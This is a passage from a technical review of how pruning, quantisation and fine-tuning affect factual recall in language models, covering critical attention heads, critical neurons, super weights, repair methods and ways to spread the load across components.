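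A preliminary experiment on LLaMA-13B compared pruning the attention layers with pruning the MLP layers. Removing 60% of the MLP weights lowered accuracy on trivia by 14 percentage points more than removing 60% of the attention weights. LLaMA-13B has about twice as many weights in its MLP layers, so pruning them also removed more weights in total. But that can't fully explain the difference, because both kinds of pruning did similar harm to learning from examples. The result fits the evidence that MLP layers supply most of the factual content.

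Removing 60% of the individual attention weights doesn't necessarily remove any whole head, so this result doesn't show that attention heads are dispensable. A critical head might keep enough of its largest weights to go on working, whereas head pruning would remove all of its weights.

### Factual accuracy and perplexity

Developers often judge a pruned model by its perplexity on ordinary text, but this can hide a loss of factual recall. In *Compressing LLMs*, Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) assembled a set of tests called LLM-KICK and applied it to pruned versions of Vicuna, a family of chatbots built on LLaMA. Perplexity changed little until 45% to 60% of the weights were gone. On FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions, the pruned models still answered fluently but were often wrong. Several pruning methods stayed within 5% of the original accuracy only until 20% or 25% of the weights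 were removed, and none did at 30% to 35%.

This loss can have little effect on perplexity, which averages over every token in a text, because few tokens depend on a particular fact. Suppose ten tokens in a thousand do, and pruning lowers the probability of each from 50% to 5%. The model has lost most of its ability to state those facts, but if nothing else changes, its perplexity rises by only 2.3%. An increase of that size would raise LLaMA-13B's perplexity from 6.6 to about 6.75. Jin and colleagues measured 6.8 after removing 30% of that model's weights.

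Measured recall also falls less on multiple-choice tests, because the model only has to pick the right option. Jaiswal and colleagues found a more gradual decline on MMLU than on FreebaseQA. Even with half their weights removed, the models could still answer questions from documents in the prompt, as Jin and colleagues had found.

The worst results came from pruning in fixed patterns, such as keeping two weights in every four, which some graphics processors can run faster. These patterns cut accuracy on FreebaseQA by at least half. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (Kodathala and Vunnam, 2026) repeated the test on newer models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, comparing two fixed patterns with a method in which another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose which layers to prune and by how much.

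| Model | Pruning method | Weights removed | MMLU | FreebaseQA | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0% | 77.4% | 50.6% | 9.7 |
| | Two of every four weights | 42.4% | 31.4% | 0.2% | 103.0 |
| | Four of every eight weights | 42.4% | 36.3% | 1.3% | 60.7 |
| | Layers chosen by Gemini | 43.0% | 56.7% | 25.2% | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 0% | 71.3% | 32.4% | 13.6 |
| | Four of every eight weights | 45.2% | 29.2% | 0.5% | 81.3 |
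| | Layers chosen by Gemini | 45.6% | 44.4% | 2.1% | 39.4 |

Pruning again reduced factual recall more than exam scores. On MMLU, where guessing gives about 25%, the Gemini-guided versions kept 60% and 42% of the intact models' lead over guessing. On FreebaseQA, they kept 50% and 6% of the original accuracy. But these results don't reproduce the finding that perplexity looks acceptable, because it nearly doubled in the larger Gemini-guided model and at least doubled in every other pruned model.

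The comparison also doesn't show how much Gemini's guidance helped. The two baselines removed weights in a fixed pattern and chose them by size alone. The Gemini-guided method had no fixed pattern and used Wanda's scores, so it might have done better even if it had pruned every layer by the same amount.

### Removing heads and losing memorised passages

These studies prune weights throughout the model. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed only attention heads. They found that GPT-2 XL predicted Wikipedia text better after losing 729 of its 1,200 heads (61%). They also counted how many passages from its training data the model could still continue exactly, with prompts and continuations of 16, 32 or 50 tokens each.

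| Measure | Intact model | 729 selected heads removed | 729 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages of 16 tokens | 5,590 | 315 | 140 |
| Passages of 32 tokens | 5,540 | 473 | 330 |
| Passages of 50 tokens | 4,800 | 1,103 | 910 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 10.08 | 9.16 | 146.82 |

With the selected heads removed, the model reproduced 94% fewer of the shortest passages, 91% fewer of the middle ones and 77% fewer of the longest. Removing heads at random reduced memorisation even more, but only by ruining the model, as the survival calculation would predict. If GPT-2 XL had just three heads it could not work without, random removal on this scale would leave all three in place about 6% of the time.

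The lower perplexity is less surprising given that Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro chose which heads to remove by training gates on Wikipedia text from the same collection as the test text, though not the same passages. Closing a head's gate adapts the model to that kind of writing. When they trained the gates on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, they removed fewer heads, and different ones. Memorisation still fell by 80% for passages of 32 tokens, so it does not seem to depend on one small group of heads.

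However, the random control in the LAMBADA experiment has exactly the same three counts of memorised passages as the Wikipedia experiment, although it removed 558 heads rather than 729. At least one set of figures is probably a copying error.

Reciting a passage is much more fragile than recalling a fact, because a single wrong token counts as failure. A pruned model that got each token of a memorised passage right 92.6% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only $0.926^{32} \approx 8.5\%$ of the 32-token passages. That matches the share that survived, so the loss per token could be quite small. However, longer passages survived more often, while this calculation predicts that they would survive less often. Perhaps the longer prompts that came with them helped the model.

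The pruned model was less certain of its next token, especially on memorised text. The average gap between the scores of its top two candidates fell from 7.68 to 3.86 on memorised text, but only from 2.02 to 1.76 on other text. However, a model that can no longer reproduce a memorised sentence may still be able to recall the fact it contains.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro didn't test factual recall, and the outcome is hard to predict. Their method leaves every MLP layer intact, so most of the stored facts may still be there. But the 61% of heads it removed may have included some that carry facts to the end of the prompt. Researchers could find out by asking the pruned GPT-2 XL the roughly 1,200 factual questions that Geva and colleagues used with the intact model.

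### Choosing which heads to keep

The simplest way to rank heads is by the size of their weights. This takes no test data, but a head with small weights can still do something essential. The method did very poorly on the Qwen-based models that Mishra pruned. When it was used to remove 40 of the 336 heads in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy on GSM8K's school word problems was 1.2%, compared with roughly 30% when Mishra ranked heads by the effect of ablating them.

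A second option is to estimate how sensitive the model is to each head. Michel and colleagues used

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\,a^h(x)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial a^h(x)}\right|$$

where $a^h(x)$ is the head's output on input $x$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss. The score is high when a small change in the head's output would have a large effect. Taking the absolute value prevents examples on which the head helps from cancelling those on which it hurts. One forward and one backward pass per example give scores for every head, which is much cheaper than ablating them in turn. The formula can go wrong if removing the whole head has a very different effect from turning it down slightly.

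Learned gates, which Voita and colleagues used, choose all the heads together. In the version by Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, head $h$ of layer $l$ has a trainable number $\alpha_{l,h}$, and the head stays on only if $\sigma(\alpha_{l,h})$ is above 0.5. They keep the model's weights fixed and minimise

$$\max\left(0,\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{gated}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}} - \log r\right) + \lambda\sum_{l,h}\sigma(\alpha_{l,h})$$

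The first term penalises the gated model if its perplexity exceeds $r$ times that of the original. With $r = 1$, the gated model avoids a penalty only if it predicts at least as well as the original. The second term pushes the gates shut. This method can remove one of two similar heads and keep the other, but it protects only what the model needs to predict the training text. If that text is ordinary prose, a head that matters for rare facts may hardly affect the loss, and the second term will push its gate shut.

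Causal attribution, the fourth approach, measures what happens when each head is switched off. Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, masked one head at a time and recorded the average increase in loss, $\Delta(h)$. They then converted this into an importance factor between 1 and 10 and multiplied it by the size of each weight:

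$$I(h) = 1 + 9\,\frac{\Delta(h) - \Delta_{\min}}{\Delta_{\max} - \Delta_{\min}}, \qquad S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,I(h)$$

A weight of 0.02 in the most important head scores 0.2, while a weight of 0.1 in the least important head scores 0.1, so the method removes the larger weight first. Sheth and colleagues prune individual weights because they found that removing whole heads was brittle, and because heads in the models they tested share keys and values.

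The results are mixed. With 20% of its weights removed, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 70.8% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge when pruned with the causal method and 43.9% when pruned with Wanda, compared with 81.1% when intact. On GSM8K, it scored 65.4% with the causal method and 72.1% with Wanda. With 50% removed, the model solved almost no GSM8K problems under either method, and the causal method raised perplexity far more than Wanda did. Wanda's GSM8K score was higher with 20% of the weights removed than with 10%, so some of these differences are probably noise.

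This method is particularly weak at preserving facts because it gives each MLP layer the average score of the attention heads beside it, instead of measuring the layer's own importance. An MLP layer that stores many facts could lose many of its weights if the heads beside it are unimportant. Sheth and colleagues attribute the collapse at 50% to this crude scoring of MLP layers.

Scoring heads one at a time can also miss two heads that back each other up, and pruning may then remove both.

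### Scoring the wrong tokens

Even a causal score can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. Mishra studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and compared two ways of scoring their heads. Both measured how much ablating a head raised the loss, one on the final answer and the other on the reasoning.

The reasoning usually contains the final answer already, so the model only has to repeat it. The loss on the answer tokens was therefore close to zero, and scores based on it hardly distinguished one head from another. When Mishra used these scores to prune two 1.5-billion-parameter models, accuracy on GSM8K was 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points lower than with scores based on the reasoning. For the two 7-billion-parameter models, accuracy was 20.5 points lower in one and 1.1 points higher in the other, but there were too few repetitions to establish either difference.

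The same mistake is easy to make with facts. If the prompts used to score heads include the answer, as an option in a list or in a supporting passage, the highest-scoring heads will be those that copy from the prompt. Pruning by these scores could then keep the retrieval heads and remove the heads needed for recall.

Mishra also found that accuracy held up at first and then dropped sharply. Even with the better scores, the four models lost half their accuracy once pruning had removed between 12% and 15% of their query heads. The models still gave answers in the right form, so they had lost reasoning ability. A developer who tested only at 5% and 20% would miss where the drop occurs. Recall could drop at a lower or higher pruning level than arithmetic, and that level may differ between relations.

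Mishra predicted in advance that using the wrong scores would do the most harm in the models where those scores were most concentrated, but found no support for this. The extra loss was largest in the model with the least concentrated scores and almost zero in the model with the most concentrated scores. The rank correlation across all four models was −0.80, but four points are too few to establish the opposite relationship, and two of them are very noisy. The effect of concentration is also hard to separate from model type and size, because the two models with the most concentrated scores were both DeepSeek reasoning models, and the larger model in each pair had more concentrated scores. Mishra measured concentration in the flawed final-answer scores, so the test has little bearing on whether pruning does more harm when recall is concentrated.

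Mishra advises judging pruned models by accuracy rather than perplexity, and says perplexity barely moved when reasoning collapsed. But in the smaller DeepSeek model, the average loss on reasoning tokens rose by 3.18, which multiplies perplexity by about 24. Perplexity and accuracy disagreed only in the two larger models, where the accuracy results were uncertain.

### Circuits that vanish and circuits that reverse

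Pruning can make a model stop favouring the right answer or start favouring a wrong one. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) found both failures in GPT-2 small on the name-tracking task, where the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Earlier research had identified 26 heads involved in this task. Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed 30%, 50% or 70% of the model's heads or MLP neurons, choosing them by weight size or at random.

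Removing half the heads by weight size also removed the ones that copy the right name to the output, and accuracy fell from 94.8% to 45.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Removing 30% of the MLP neurons left all 26 heads in place, but accuracy fell to 17.7%, far below chance. One of the copying heads, L9H6, put 65% of its attention on the wrong name and only 5% on the right one. It could still copy a name, but the damaged MLP layers no longer provided the information it needed to find the right one.

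Perplexity on simple stories ranked the two damaged models in the wrong order. It was 74.6 in the model that preferred the wrong name and 140.1 in the model with a random 30% of its heads removed, which still had 36.4% accuracy. Any developer would have noticed that both models were badly damaged, however, because the intact model's perplexity was 11.5.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka also don't make clear which neurons they removed. They say their method removes the neurons with the smallest weights, as is usual, but they attribute the reversal to losing those with the largest. If the code removed the neurons with the largest weights, the result would be a poor guide to ordinary pruning.

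Name tracking doesn't test factual recall, but a second task came somewhat closer. The model had to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. This task relies mostly on MLP layers. Removing 30% of the neurons by weight size lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 0.2%, while removing 30% of the heads in the same way left it at 66.1%.

Pruning could also make a model repeat the subject of a question instead of recalling the answer. Lv and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, attention heads bring "France" to the end of the prompt, and a late MLP layer then makes "Paris" score higher than "France". If pruning damaged that layer but spared the heads, the model might confidently answer that the capital of France is France. Researchers could check for this by recording which wrong answers a pruned model gives as well as how many.

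### Restoring what pruning removed

Developers usually follow pruning with some further training. A common method is LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation*, proposed a more direct repair. They run the same input through the original and the pruned model and record the difference in each head's output:

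$$\delta z = z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{pruned}}$$

They collect these differences over many examples and break them down into a set of common directions, $v_i$. For the heads that seem most useful for recovery, they then add a correction to the pruned output:

$$z_{\text{restored}} = z_{\text{pruned}} + \sum_i \beta_i v_i + b$$

Training sets the strengths $\beta_i$ and the extra vector $b$, while the pruned weights stay at zero. In a demonstration, Feng and colleagues used Wanda to remove half the weights of LLaMA-7B and tested it on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. A simpler version of the correction, without training, restored the selected heads' preference for the right answer to about its original level and raised the model's accuracy more than LoRA did.

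This kind of repair is probably less suited to facts, because the correction is the same for every input. If a pruned head used to add "Paris" for France and "Rome" for Italy, a fixed vector can restore only what the two outputs have in common, such as a general preference for capital cities. It could still help if the facts are intact elsewhere and the model has lost only a constant signal that its later layers rely on. Comparing zero and mean ablation can help identify such cases. If recall fails when a head's output is set to zero but survives when it is replaced with its average, a fixed correction may be enough to make up for removing the head.

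Further training can restore specific facts, but only if it covers them or repairs the mechanism the model uses to recall them. Researchers can tell which happened by testing the model on facts that were not in the further training. If only the trained facts come back, the model has relearned them. If others come back too, they were probably still in its weights.

### A procedure for pruning without losing facts

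No study has yet combined head pruning with a thorough test of factual recall. The evidence suggests the following order of work:

1. Find the critical heads with questions that don't contain their answers. Include groups of heads as well as single ones, since a backup may hide the importance of its partner, and add some ordinary text and arithmetic to catch universal heads.
2. Protect whole KV groups. If any query head in a group is critical, keep the shared keys and values and, unless tests show that they can go, the other query heads. This costs little when recall is concentrated. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, protecting the critical first-layer group would put only 1.8% of the query heads off limits. Removing query heads elsewhere saves less memory than it seems to, because a group's keys and values have to stay until its last query head is gone.
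3. Prune the rest in steps of one or two per cent, and score the remaining heads again after each step. A head that was spare at the start may have become necessary. Measure speed as well. When Michel and colleagues removed half of BERT's heads, it ran 17.5% faster on large batches but only 1.9% faster on single examples.
4. After each step, ask for facts in plain sentences, without options or supporting text, and compare the results with those of the intact model. Report each relation separately, because a model could lose spouses and keep constellations. Separate common facts from rare ones too, or an average dominated by famous subjects may hide the loss of obscure ones. A relation needs several hundred questions; with 100 questions and 60% accuracy, the margin of error is about ten points either way. The probability of the right answer may reveal damage before accuracy falls.
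5. If recall has dropped, try a fixed correction first and further training second, and test both on facts outside the recovery data. If neither works, put back the heads removed in the last step. Where the application allows it, supplying the facts in the prompt is another option, since pruned models keep the ability to use a prompt for longer than they keep the facts.

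## Whether concentration makes a model fragile in use

A developer chooses what to prune, but a model in use can also suffer unplanned damage. Faulty hardware or tampering can alter its weights. Quantisation lowers numerical precision, which adds a small error to almost every number. Fine-tuning changes many weights at once. Unusual inputs, such as a misspelt name, leave the heads intact but give them data that was rare in training. Ablation directly imitates only the damage from faulty hardware or tampering, so it can't show by itself that a model with one critical head will perform worse after quantisation or fine-tuning, or on unusual inputs.

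Zeroing a head is only a rough imitation even of a hardware fault. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the critical first-layer KV head and its six query heads have about 2.75 million weights, or 0.18% of the model. A fault in one random weight would almost always miss them, and a hit would usually change only one of those weights. But a flipped bit can make a weight enormous instead of zero. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.01 into about $3 \times 10^{36}$, which could ruin the output from almost anywhere in the model.

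### A few neurons or a single weight

Parts much smaller than a head can be critical. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters for neurons that language ability depends on. A neuron here is one of the numbers a model component computes. The researchers added random noise to an input 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their values changed. They then switched off neurons one by one, starting with the highest-ranked, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. This took between 3 and 45 neurons, and ten or fewer in 15 of the models. The table shows some of the results on Wikipedia text.

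| Model | Neurons switched off | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.4 | 3.9 million |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3 | 18.2 | 1.8 million |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11 | 12.4 | 401 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 9.8 | 96,400 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |

Factual recall fails along with a model's other abilities when its critical neurons are disabled. When Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for the capital of France, the probability of "Paris" was 74% with one critical neuron disabled, 46% with two and 0.0005% with all three. With their critical neurons disabled, three of the largest models scored zero on all seven tests, which included mathematics, programming and factual questions. They answered simple questions with rows of backslashes or garbled characters.

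In the controls, most neurons mattered far less than the critical ones. Switching off 1,000 random attention neurons in Llama-3.2-3B raised perplexity from 13.5 to 14.1, and switching off the 1,000 highest-ranked ones raised it to 14.8. But in Qwen2.5-0.5B, switching off the 1,000 highest-ranked attention neurons raised it from 18.2 to 109. These were scattered neurons, not whole heads, so these results don't rule out critical heads. Nearly all the critical neurons were in the matrices that produce the MLP layers' outputs, so a closer control would have used random neurons from the same matrices.

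Like heads-to-80%, the number of critical neurons depends on the threshold. For Qwen2.5-32B, changing the threshold from a tenfold to a hundredfold rise in perplexity increased the count from 45 to more than 1,000.

In Llama-3.2-1B, switching off all four critical neurons raised perplexity from 17.9 to 1.6 million, but switching off any three never raised it above 25, so any one of the four is enough to prevent the collapse. Although such a model is easy to break deliberately, it is unlikely to break by accident. If each neuron failed independently one time in 1,000, all four would fail together one time in a trillion.

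Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that removing a single "super weight" in some models could raise perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. These weights produce exceptionally large activations, so researchers can find them by running the model once.

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) repeated the test. Five models collapsed when the researchers zeroed super weights at the published locations. In OLMo-1B, perplexity rose 3,663-fold and accuracy on easy science questions fell from 60.7% to 27.0%, close to guessing. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose about 4,400-fold, but accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

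Subramanian and colleagues found no effect in five other models, but for these they had picked only the largest weights. Qin and colleagues found 11 critical neurons in one of the five, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, so a search by size can evidently miss a model's weak points.

### How they compare with critical heads

Critical neurons and super weights most resemble the universal heads that Bair and colleagues found. Both are rare, and losing either harms many abilities at once. Both also often lie in early layers, though critical neurons cluster in the last layers too.

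Attention heads move information between positions, while a super weight produces one huge number in an MLP layer that later layers rely on. The two may be linked. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) found that removing super weights from Qwen3-MoE weakened its attention to the first token. Many heads normally attend to that token, so losing the super weights might disturb all of them at once.

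The two kinds of concentration don't seem to increase together. Qwen2.5-0.5B depends less on its first layer's attention than Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B do, but it collapsed after losing three neurons, while they collapsed after losing 11 and 10, respectively. Qin and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions, which may differ from the ones Venkatesh used. Still, a count of critical heads is not a general measure of how fragile a model is.

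Larger models are not reliably more robust. *Too Big to Fail* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) found that larger GPT-2 models had to lose a larger share of their heads before performance fell by a similar amount. The study measured perplexity on spoken descriptions of a picture, and half of the heads removed at each step were the least important ones. However, the number of critical neurons does not steadily rise or fall with model size.

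### What lower precision does to facts

Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. *Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested its effect on 9,696 factual queries. The table gives percentage accuracy for models at full precision and with quantised weights.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit (bitsandbytes) | 4-bit (bitsandbytes) | 4-bit (AWQ) | 4-bit (GPTQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
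| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3 | 63.0 | 60.7 | 60.6 | 60.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.1 | 73.1 | 70.3 | 70.6 | 25.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.6 | 77.0 | 72.2 | 71.8 | not clearly reported |

Quantizing to eight bits barely reduced accuracy, and quantizing to four bits usually reduced it by three to six points. The exception was the GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-14B, whose accuracy fell from 59% to 1% on people's mothers and from 58% to 2% on company chief executives. Its accuracy fell least on relations with few possible answers, from 100% to 79% on capitals and from 96% to 92% on national languages.

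The facts were probably not gone. On a second set of single-fact questions, the GPTQ version scored 45.2%, compared with 40.5% for the original. A problem with the prompt format or with that one run could explain the contrast. Wang and colleagues conclude that no loss was severe enough to make quantisation impractical, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 25%.

Quantising activations, the numbers a model computes as it runs, can do more harm. A simple four-bit method has whole-number levels from −7 to 7 and sets the step between them by the largest entry in the vector:

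$$s = \frac{\max_j |h_j|}{7}, \qquad \hat{h}_j = s \cdot \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{h_j}{s}\right)$$

If the vector is $(70, 4, 3, -2)$, the step is 10 and the result is $(70, 0, 0, 0)$. The large entry makes the step so coarse that the other three round to zero. Engineers therefore often rotate the vector first, which mixes its entries. A standard rotation gives $(37.5, 35.5, 36.5, 30.5)$, and rounding and rotating back gives about $(72.3, 2.7, 2.7, -2.7)$, where the small entries are inaccurate but no longer zero.

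*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) measured how activation quantisation affects recall. With rotation and well-chosen settings, perplexity rose by 6% to 16%, while accuracy on questions the models had to answer from memory fell by 10% to 23%. The losses were largest for rare facts. Each of the four models lost 43% to 51% of the correct answers that none of the other three gave. Of the correct answers that all the others also gave, three models lost 6% to 9% and the fourth lost 19%.

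This seems to result more from many small errors changing weakly stored answers than from one broken component. Random noise had a similar pattern of effects. In Llama-3.2-3B, noise of the same overall strength as the quantisation error made the model miss 506 of the 777 questions it had answered correctly, compared with 227 for the quantisation error itself.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu also found that the damage to in-context retrieval passed through a few dozen attention heads, with no single head responsible. Keeping those heads at eight bits did not repair the damage. Protecting the heads that matter may therefore achieve little if their inputs are already inaccurate.

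Nobody appears to have measured how quantisation changes the critical heads for factual recall, but two related results suggest that it could change them. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) reports that the query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends, are the most sensitive to quantisation. *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift* studies heads that attend mainly to the first token. It reports that four-bit weights largely preserved the overall ranking of these heads but changed which ones passed the cut-off. Repeating Venkatesh's test on a four-bit Qwen2.5-1.5B would take little compute.

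### Further training, retraining and unusual inputs

Fine-tuning seems to leave critical neurons where they were. Switching off the same three neurons raised perplexity from 5.5 to 51,351 in the base version of Qwen2.5-72B and from 6.5 to 22,315 in the instruction-tuned version. Qin and colleagues also found that critical neurons persisted across three 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

However, changing only the most important weights is a poor way to fine-tune. When Subramanian and colleagues trained between 100 and 8,192 of the super-weight candidates in OLMo-1B and froze everything else, accuracy on science questions fell to about 25%. Training 4,096 random weights from the same kind of matrix instead raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%. LoRA, applied to the attention matrices, reached about 67% without changing the super weights.

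For heads, the evidence again comes from in-context retrieval. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) matched retrieval heads by layer and head number across copies of a model fine-tuned on different data. It is unknown whether factual recall also stays in the same heads after fine-tuning.

Training a model again from scratch is a harsher test. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained up to 50 copies of small GPT-style models from different random starting points. For each head $i$ in one copy, they looked for the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of every other copy:

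$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\max_j \cos\left(A_i, A_j^{(n)}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of copies and $A$ is a head's attention pattern, with the similarity averaged over prompts. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity per layer fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to 0.70 in layer 5, so early heads are the easiest to identify across copies. This should help with tracking a first-layer bottleneck, although two heads can attend to the same tokens and extract different information from them.

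There is almost no direct evidence on whether concentration makes a model more fragile on unusual inputs. If the first-layer unit in Qwen2.5-1.5B assembles names, misspelt or rare names that split into many tokens would be hardest for it. But one well-trained unit might handle them as well as twenty would. To find out, researchers would have to compare errors on such names in models that rely on a single unit and models that don't.

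### Fragile tasks carry over between models better than critical heads

*Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* (Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues, ICML 2026) gives little reason to expect that a developer could find the critical heads in one model and protect the corresponding ones in another. The researchers tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on eight tasks that require extracting a fact from a US company's annual filing. For each task, they ranked the retrieval heads, ablated the top ones and measured accuracy on all eight tasks.

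Removing the heads selected for one task caused widespread damage to other tasks in the same model. After adjusting for the number of heads removed, the damage from removing a task's heads in one model barely predicted the damage in another ($R^2$ = 0.02 to 0.15). The tasks that collapsed were more consistent across models ($R^2$ = 0.18 to 0.59).

If each comparison has only eight points, unrelated numbers would give an average $R^2$ of about 0.14, so the first range may be due to chance, and the low end of the second is barely above the chance average. The heads did carry the answers, though, since restoring their original outputs recovered much or nearly all of the lost log-probability, while restoring random heads or other heads from the same layers did not.

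These tasks test in-context retrieval, because the filing contains the answer. The same pattern might hold for stored facts: obscure facts would be fragile in every model, and the critical heads would differ from model to model. The study can't establish that.

### Whether a concentrated model is easier to protect and monitor

A small, stable set of critical parts is also easier to protect. A backup of the critical first-layer group in Qwen2.5-1.5B would take up about 5.5 megabytes at 16 bits per weight, and a developer could use it to detect and reverse any change to those weights.

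Keeping a few numbers at higher precision can also help. Yu, Wang and colleagues found that preserving the super activations made simple rounding competitive with more elaborate quantisation methods. In *Cherry on Top*, Cui and Wang (2024) kept a small set of critical parameters at high precision. Their version of the chatbot Vicuna-1.5, with most weights at three bits, performed about as well as the 16-bit original.

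Venkatesh argues that concentration should even help with safety monitoring. In Qwen2.5, the same heads and layers ranked highest for its own facts and for the easier facts that all three models shared. In the two larger Pythia models, the top heads and layers differed between the two sets of facts. A monitor built on the Qwen heads should therefore behave consistently across inputs.

The comparison is biased in Qwen's favour because its two sets of facts are much more alike. The shared facts make up 70% to 86% of each Qwen model's own facts, but only 32% of Pythia-1.4B's and 24% of Pythia-6.9B's. In Pythia-160M, where the overlap is 92%, the number of ablations was also the same for both sets. A fair test would compare the shared facts only with the remaining, harder ones.

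The Qwen result would probably hold in part under that test. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave only about eight correct answers in total after the ablation, so it must also have failed on most of the 69 harder facts outside the shared set. But all the prompts were short questions in one format, and the experiment did not test long documents, other languages or attempts to mislead the model.

A more basic problem is that a monitor might learn little from such a head. The first-layer unit acts before most of the lookup and isn't specific to facts, so its activity might show that the model had failed to read a name, but probably not whether its answer was true. A late head that favours particular answers would be more informative, but late heads are the ones that vary.

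Quantisation also complicates monitoring. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) tracked features, patterns of internal activity that researchers extract from a model and try to interpret. In Pythia-70M, 98.3% of active features survived quantisation to eight-bit weights, but only 14.5% survived quantisation to four-bit weights. A developer who builds a monitor on the full-precision model would have to recheck it on the version that users run.

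### Ways to spread the load

The best-measured remedy rotates an activation vector to spread out its large values, rather than spreading work across heads. Some software can rotate the vector only in separate blocks, which may leave a few very large entries. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu rotated the whole vector in Qwen3-4B, the drop in its trivia score shrank from 11.2 to 6.0 percentage points. On inputs of 256 tokens or more, the overhead was about the same as for rotating in blocks. Rotating the whole vector changed little in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the blocks already worked well.

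Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many small MLP networks, called experts, and a penalty during training discourages them from overusing any one. Wesel tested four such models and found that only Qwen3-MoE stopped producing coherent text without its candidate super weights. Wesel suggests that the penalty spreads importance more evenly in the others, but didn't train any models to check. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports a very small set of pivotal experts in open models of this kind, so using experts evenly doesn't guarantee that they're equally important.

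Switching off random heads during training would act on the heads directly and favour backups for critical ones. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 90% when a critical head is on and 1% when it is off, and each head is off 10% of the time. The average loss is $0.9 \times 0.105 + 0.1 \times 4.605 \approx 0.56$. With two interchangeable heads, both are off only 1% of the time and the loss falls to about 0.15. In a model with shared keys and values, training would have to switch off whole KV heads, or the bottleneck could remain.

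Duplicating heads would probably reduce a model's capacity, since a head that duplicates another can't do something else. No one seems to have measured either this loss or the benefit of duplication for factual recall. Qin and colleagues also propose redundant pathways and training against simulated damage, but they tested neither.

Duplicating a critical head after training is simpler. Two copies that each contribute half the original output leave the intact model unchanged, and losing one halves the signal instead of removing it. Whether half is enough would need testing, but results for critical neurons are somewhat encouraging. Halving all seven critical neurons in Llama-3.3-70B raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1, whereas reducing them to 30% raised it to 2,194. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one extra KV head would add about 1.8% to the memory for keys and values. The duplicate would protect against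 a fault in one copy but not against quantisation, because identical heads with the same inputs would make the same rounding errors.
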